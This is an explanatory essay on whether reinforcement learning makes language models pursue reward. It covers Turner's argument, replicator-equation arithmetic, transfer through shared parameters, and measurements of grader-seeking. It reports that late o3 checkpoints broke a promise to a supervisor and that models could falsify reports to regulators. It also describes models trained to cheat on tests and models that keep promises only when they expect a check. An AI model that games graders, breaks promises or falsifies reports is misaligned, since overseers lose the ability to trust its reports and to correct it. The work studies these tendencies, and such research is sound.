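### What the word "reinforcement" fits

Turner prefers the term "reinforcement" to "reward", because "reward" suggests something the learner wants. On this view, a reward function is a schedule for shaping the learner, not a measure of how good each outcome is. Turner also uses "cognition-updater" in place of "reward".

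The warning about the word "reward" is sound, but the suggested replacements, "reinforcement" and "cognition-updater", fit the advantage better than the reward. Suppose two levers pay 10 and 11, and the baseline is 10.5. The pull that paid 10 has an advantage of −0.5, so the learner becomes less likely to repeat it, even though the payment would be called "reinforcement". If all eight answers in a GRPO group score 1, every advantage is zero and the scores produce no update.

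Both terms describe the advantage much better, in keeping with the way Sutton and Barto use "reinforcement signal".

Even without a baseline, the lever with a reward of 10 becomes less likely to be chosen on average, although Turner could reply that each single update after a positive reward strengthens the action before it. Turner's main claim still holds after this correction, because a trained network need not pursue the advantage any more than it need pursue the reward.

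### Planners, learned learners and selection

Turner's argument concerns methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which use reward only to update the policy. A planner can use reward to choose its actions, by predicting the reward each course of action would bring and picking the one with the highest. AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment, is designed to maximise reward in this way. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but doesn't think real trained systems resemble it.

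Real planners fall in between. A chess program that searches ahead picks moves with a high predicted chance of winning. It does not plan to change the stored score, because its model of the game contains only boards and moves. Whether a planner pursues its reward signal therefore depends on whether its world model includes the machinery that produces it. Turner suspects that the share of computation an agent devotes to search while acting matters most.

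Training can also build a learner inside the network. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1 on 80% of pulls and the other on 20%, with no reward otherwise, and a coin toss determines which is which at the start of each episode. The network receives its last reward as an input. A policy that ignores this input averages 0.5 per pull, while one that repeats a lever after a 1 and switches after a 0 averages 0.68 in the long run, so training favours the second policy.

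After training, the network can change its choice in response to each reward even while its weights stay fixed. This shows that a policy-gradient method can produce a policy that uses reward as information. It doesn't show that the network would choose a corrupted reward of 1 over a working lever, because a reward of 1 and a working lever always occurred together during training.

The third objection is that training selects for high reward, so an agent that pursues reward should eventually outscore all others. Turner replies that evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who mostly want other things. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies it. If the agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects scores just as well as one that pursues reward.

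*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right through the level instead. Turner's reply shows that selection doesn't guarantee a reward-seeker, but it doesn't settle what happens when reward-seeking scores slightly better than the alternatives.

### How a trait becomes more common

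The effect of such a difference is easiest to calculate for a single prompt. Take a trait that each answer either has or lacks, such as reasoning that mentions the grader, and let f be the total probability of the answers that have it. In the simplest learning rule, an answer's probability changes in proportion to itself and its advantage:

change in π(y) = α π(y) A(y)

This is the *replicator equation* from evolutionary biology, with an answer's advantage in place of a type's fitness relative to the population. The average natural policy gradient update follows it if the steps are small and every answer has its own logit. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that some other softmax policy gradients also take this form.

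Let T be 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 otherwise. Adding up the changes over all answers with the trait gives

change in f = α Σ π(y) T(y) A(y) = α Cov(T, A)

The sum equals the covariance because the average advantage is zero. A trait therefore spreads if the answers with it do better than average on that prompt.

Suppose 10% of answers have the trait and earn 0.9, while the rest earn 0.6. The average reward is 0.63, so the advantages are +0.27 and −0.03. Leaving out the step size, the trait grows at a rate of

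0.1 × 0.27 = 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.027

The middle expression is f(1 − f) times the difference in reward. Answers without the trait lose the same 0.027, even though they all received a positive reward.

On a single prompt, a trait's covariance with reward equals its covariance with advantage, since reward and advantage differ only by a constant. Across prompts, the two covariances can differ greatly. Suppose every answer to an easy prompt earns 1 and every answer to a hard one earns 0. If 90% of the easy answers but only 10% of the hard ones contain a joke, jokes have a covariance of 0.2 with reward. But every advantage is zero, so training doesn't make jokes more common.

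In biology, the covariance is the selection term of the *Price equation*, which also has a term for changes that occur while a trait is passed on. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* stresses that this equation is a way of keeping track of change, so it doesn't explain why a trait gets more reward. A positive covariance also doesn't mean that the trait caused the higher reward. If models that mention the grader also tend to check their work, mentions of the grader can spread even if only the checking raises reward.

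The formula also clarifies the dispute with Turner, whose 2022 argument made two assumptions. The first was that f was close to zero, because thoughts about reward were almost absent at the start. The second was that the difference in reward was zero, because task-focused thoughts earned just as much. Pretraining undermines the first assumption. The second has to be tested by measuring the difference in reward, which may vary from task to task.

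Training uses advantages to update a policy, but the policy can't achieve a high average advantage, because the average over its own actions is always zero. If a model does come to pursue a quantity from the training process, that quantity is more plausibly the reward or the grader's approval.

### The effect of a rare start

With a step size of 0.1 and a constant reward difference of 0.3, the replicator rule adds 0.03 to the trait's log-odds at each update. The ordinary policy gradient, applied to a single logit for the trait, adds 0.03 × f(1 − f), where f is the trait's probability. This is much less when the trait is rare.

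| Starting frequency | Updates to reach 90%, replicator rule | Updates to reach 90%, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 146 | about 890 |
| 0.1% | 303 | about 34,000 |

Making the trait a hundred times rarer roughly doubles the time under one rule and multiplies it by nearly 40 under the other. Language-model trainers generally use neither rule in its pure form, but the comparison shows why a trait's frequency before reinforcement learning can matter so much. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the group Geodesic, calls this kind of behaviour "rich-get-richer".

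Neither rule changes anything at a frequency of zero. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly argues that the reward function can evaluate only the motivations that the model tries. This suggests influencing what a model tries early in training as well as what its grader rewards.

The *behavioral selection model* describes how cognitive patterns gain influence in an AI, without assuming a particular learning rule. It defines a cognitive pattern as a computation inside an AI that influences the AI's actions (quoted in Betley, 2026, *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*). A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that causes the pattern to be selected, and its initial likelihood also matters.

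These two parts resemble evidence and prior probability in Bayes' rule. The resemblance is exact under the replicator rule, because a trait's final log-odds are its initial log-odds plus the sum of the pushes it received. The behavioral selection model is broader, since it can include selection by things other than reward, such as developers choosing which model to release. It also measures a pattern's influence by how the AI would have acted without it, whereas the covariance only records which answers had the trait.

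Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would do about as well as possible under such selection, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. Its suggestions include *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt permits or asks for the undesired behaviour, so that a model can earn the reward while still doing what its developers want.

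### What shared parameters change

The replicator equation assumes that changing the model on one prompt leaves the others alone. In a neural network, the same weights serve all prompts. For a trait with frequency f on some prompt, a small update changes that frequency by approximately

α ∇f · average of A(y) ∇ log π(y)

where the average covers the answers to every prompt in training. The dot compares two directions in parameter space. An update made on one prompt makes the trait more common on another if the two directions agree, even if the trait earns nothing extra there.

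Suppose mentioning the grader adds 0.3 to the reward on a coding prompt but subtracts 0.1 on a chat prompt. If each prompt has its own logit for mentioning the grader, training makes mentions more common on the coding prompt and rarer on the chat prompt. If the two prompts share one logit, and mentions are equally common on both, the updates add up to a positive total, so mentions also become more common on the chat prompt, where they lower the reward.

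Shared parameters can also make a trait spread even if it doesn't itself covary with reward. A model that learns to look for test files may become more likely to reason about graders because the same weights support both. Trait frequencies can also drift under random rewards, where the covariance is zero on average.

*Physics of RL*, a blog post, builds a toy model of reward-seeking around such transfer. It sorts a model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. If p is the share with such reasoning, then in each environment

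expected reward = p × reward-seeking skill + (1 − p) × local skill

Each skill is the average reward of the corresponding attempts. Both skills improve with practice, and the one the model uses more often improves faster. A change in p or in either skill can carry over to other environments.

A trait with a constant reward advantage always takes over eventually, but a trait whose advantage shrinks may not. In the earlier example, the trait starts at a frequency of 10% and spreads by the replicator rule, with a reward difference of 0.3. If the other answers improve so that this difference shrinks by 2% per update, the trait's log-odds rise by a total of 0.03/0.02 = 1.5. The trait stops spreading at a frequency of 33%, because answers without it then earn just as much.

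If the same training is split among four environments and local skill doesn't transfer between them, each difference shrinks a quarter as fast. If the trait transfers fully, every update still makes it more common in all four. Its log-odds rise by 6 in total, and it ends at 98%.

*Physics of RL* finds the same tendency in its model and uses it to propose that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. For a given starting frequency of reward-seeking reasoning, the post calculates the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to prevail, which it calls the *critical diversity*. The rarer the reasoning is at first, the more environments are needed, and the relation is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. Simulations with up to 10,000 non-identical environments gave a similar pattern.

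These results rest on the assumption that reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as other skills. According to the post, several of its assumptions are unrealistic, including that attempts divide strictly into two kinds and that the two skills don't overlap. One commenter objected that if reward-seeking still relies on local skill in every environment, a model might do better to put its effort directly into that skill. The commenter added that arithmetic probably generalises well too, and it isn't reward-seeking.

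That last point considerably limits the diversity argument. Varied training favours whatever transfers, which could just as easily be careful reading of the user's request as attention to the grader. Diversity favours reward-seeking in particular only if the grader rewards something that careful work on the task doesn't achieve, or if reasoning about the grader is easier to learn.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, replaces such stories with a general framework. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and the other authors verified it experimentally on several reinforcement learning set-ups and models. They want to identify the pressures that spread misaligned traits so that developers can address the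 root cause.

The one-prompt covariance describes only the simplest such pressure, because it leaves out transfer between prompts. Telling the pressures apart helps in deciding what to fix. Repairing the graders for some coding tasks should help if a trait spreads because it gets more reward on those tasks, but if it spreads because of shared parameters, the cause may lie in environments where nobody has noticed the trait.

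### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

A model that pursues helpfulness and one that pursues a high score behave alike whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguish the two by changing what a model believes its grader rewards. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

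Telling the model the grader's preferences in the prompt doesn't work well, because it may recognise a test. In one transcript, a model chose what users preferred over what the grader preferred, reasoning that graders would reward this choice. Højmark and colleagues instead continued training the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that describe the grader's preferences. These documents never show an AI acting on the preferences, so the model can't learn the behaviour by imitation.

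Changing only the belief about the grader caused another problem. A model that learns that graders like a certain coding style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model. In one, the grader prefers style X and some other party prefers Y. In the other, the preferences are swapped. The measure is

log-odds of X when the grader prefers X − log-odds of X when the grader prefers Y

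A positive result means that the model follows the grader over the other party, which was users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU law. The styles were harmless choices in Python, such as single or double quotation marks.

To test the method, the researchers trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing copy appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the original model's existing lean and to weak training of that copy. Even so, a change between two versions of one model is probably better evidence than a single positive score.

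They then measured four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often. The results changed little when the conflict was between two other parties. The shift toward the grader was clear on the short Python tasks and on a task about promises, but smaller and mixed on two others.

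Recall of the invented documents might just be better at later checkpoints. The small changes between other parties don't rule this out, because better recall would have little effect if a model had no strong preference between those parties to begin with. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations separately and concluded that none adequately accounts for the rise.

Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete its coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise after training on each set of documents.

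| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The belief that the grader rewards completion hardly changed the late checkpoint's behaviour: it broke its promise 87% of the time, close to its rate before it saw any documents. The rate was only 9% when it believed the grader wanted honesty, although it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. The difference between checkpoints was also large in a second task, in which the model can falsify reports to regulators.

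### What the o3 results imply for the dispute

These results count against the strongest form of Turner's conclusion, because some of the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, and this dependence grew during reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5. Suppressing that model's internal representation of graders changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation was evidently contributing to the reward.

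These results don't show that o3 passes Turner's test for a reward optimiser. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other goal. Siding with the grader about quotation marks is also different from choosing a stored number over a finished task.

A commenter under *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* doubts that o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could, and thinks that in certain coding contexts it wants to solve the task. The commenter also thinks current evidence suggests that models are partial fitness-seekers rather than pure reward optimisers. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, another commenter recalls that people often reacted to o3's reasoning by calling it "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker",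 meaning that it cared only about its score on the current task, and therefore found it less worrying.

Even a model that pursues only its current score can cause problems. If it keeps promises because it expects the grader to check, it may stop when it expects no check. Ordinary safety training may not reveal this, because a reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly gets the same scores as a model with the intended goals, so selection cannot favour either one.

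Training on flawed graders seems to strengthen the tendency. Højmark and colleagues measured two open models that outside researchers had trained to cheat on tests. When the models chose between two ways of building lists in Python, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The gap between these increases suggests that a model's earlier training matters a great deal.

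### An attempt to repeat the result on Olmo 3

Outsiders can't repeat the o3 measurements because OpenAI hasn't released the checkpoints. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026), a project from an AI safety course, reports an attempt on Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The attempt used the same approach of teaching a model conflicting preferences through invented documents, but did not reproduce the effect.

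This result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning with a checker always produces a reward-seeker. It is much weaker evidence against the finding for o3, because the two models had different pretraining, tasks and graders. In the toy models, reward-seeking can fail to spread if it is rare at the start, if the reward difference is small, or if there is too little variety.

The method could also have missed an effect, because a model that doesn't recall what the grader prefers can't act on it. Even in the original experiments, models often failed to recall the invented documents on some tasks. vigji published the code, the documents and every output, so other researchers can check how well Olmo absorbed the beliefs. A more informative experiment would start from a single open model, measure how often it reasoned about graders before the first update, and vary the length and variety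 of reinforcement learning.
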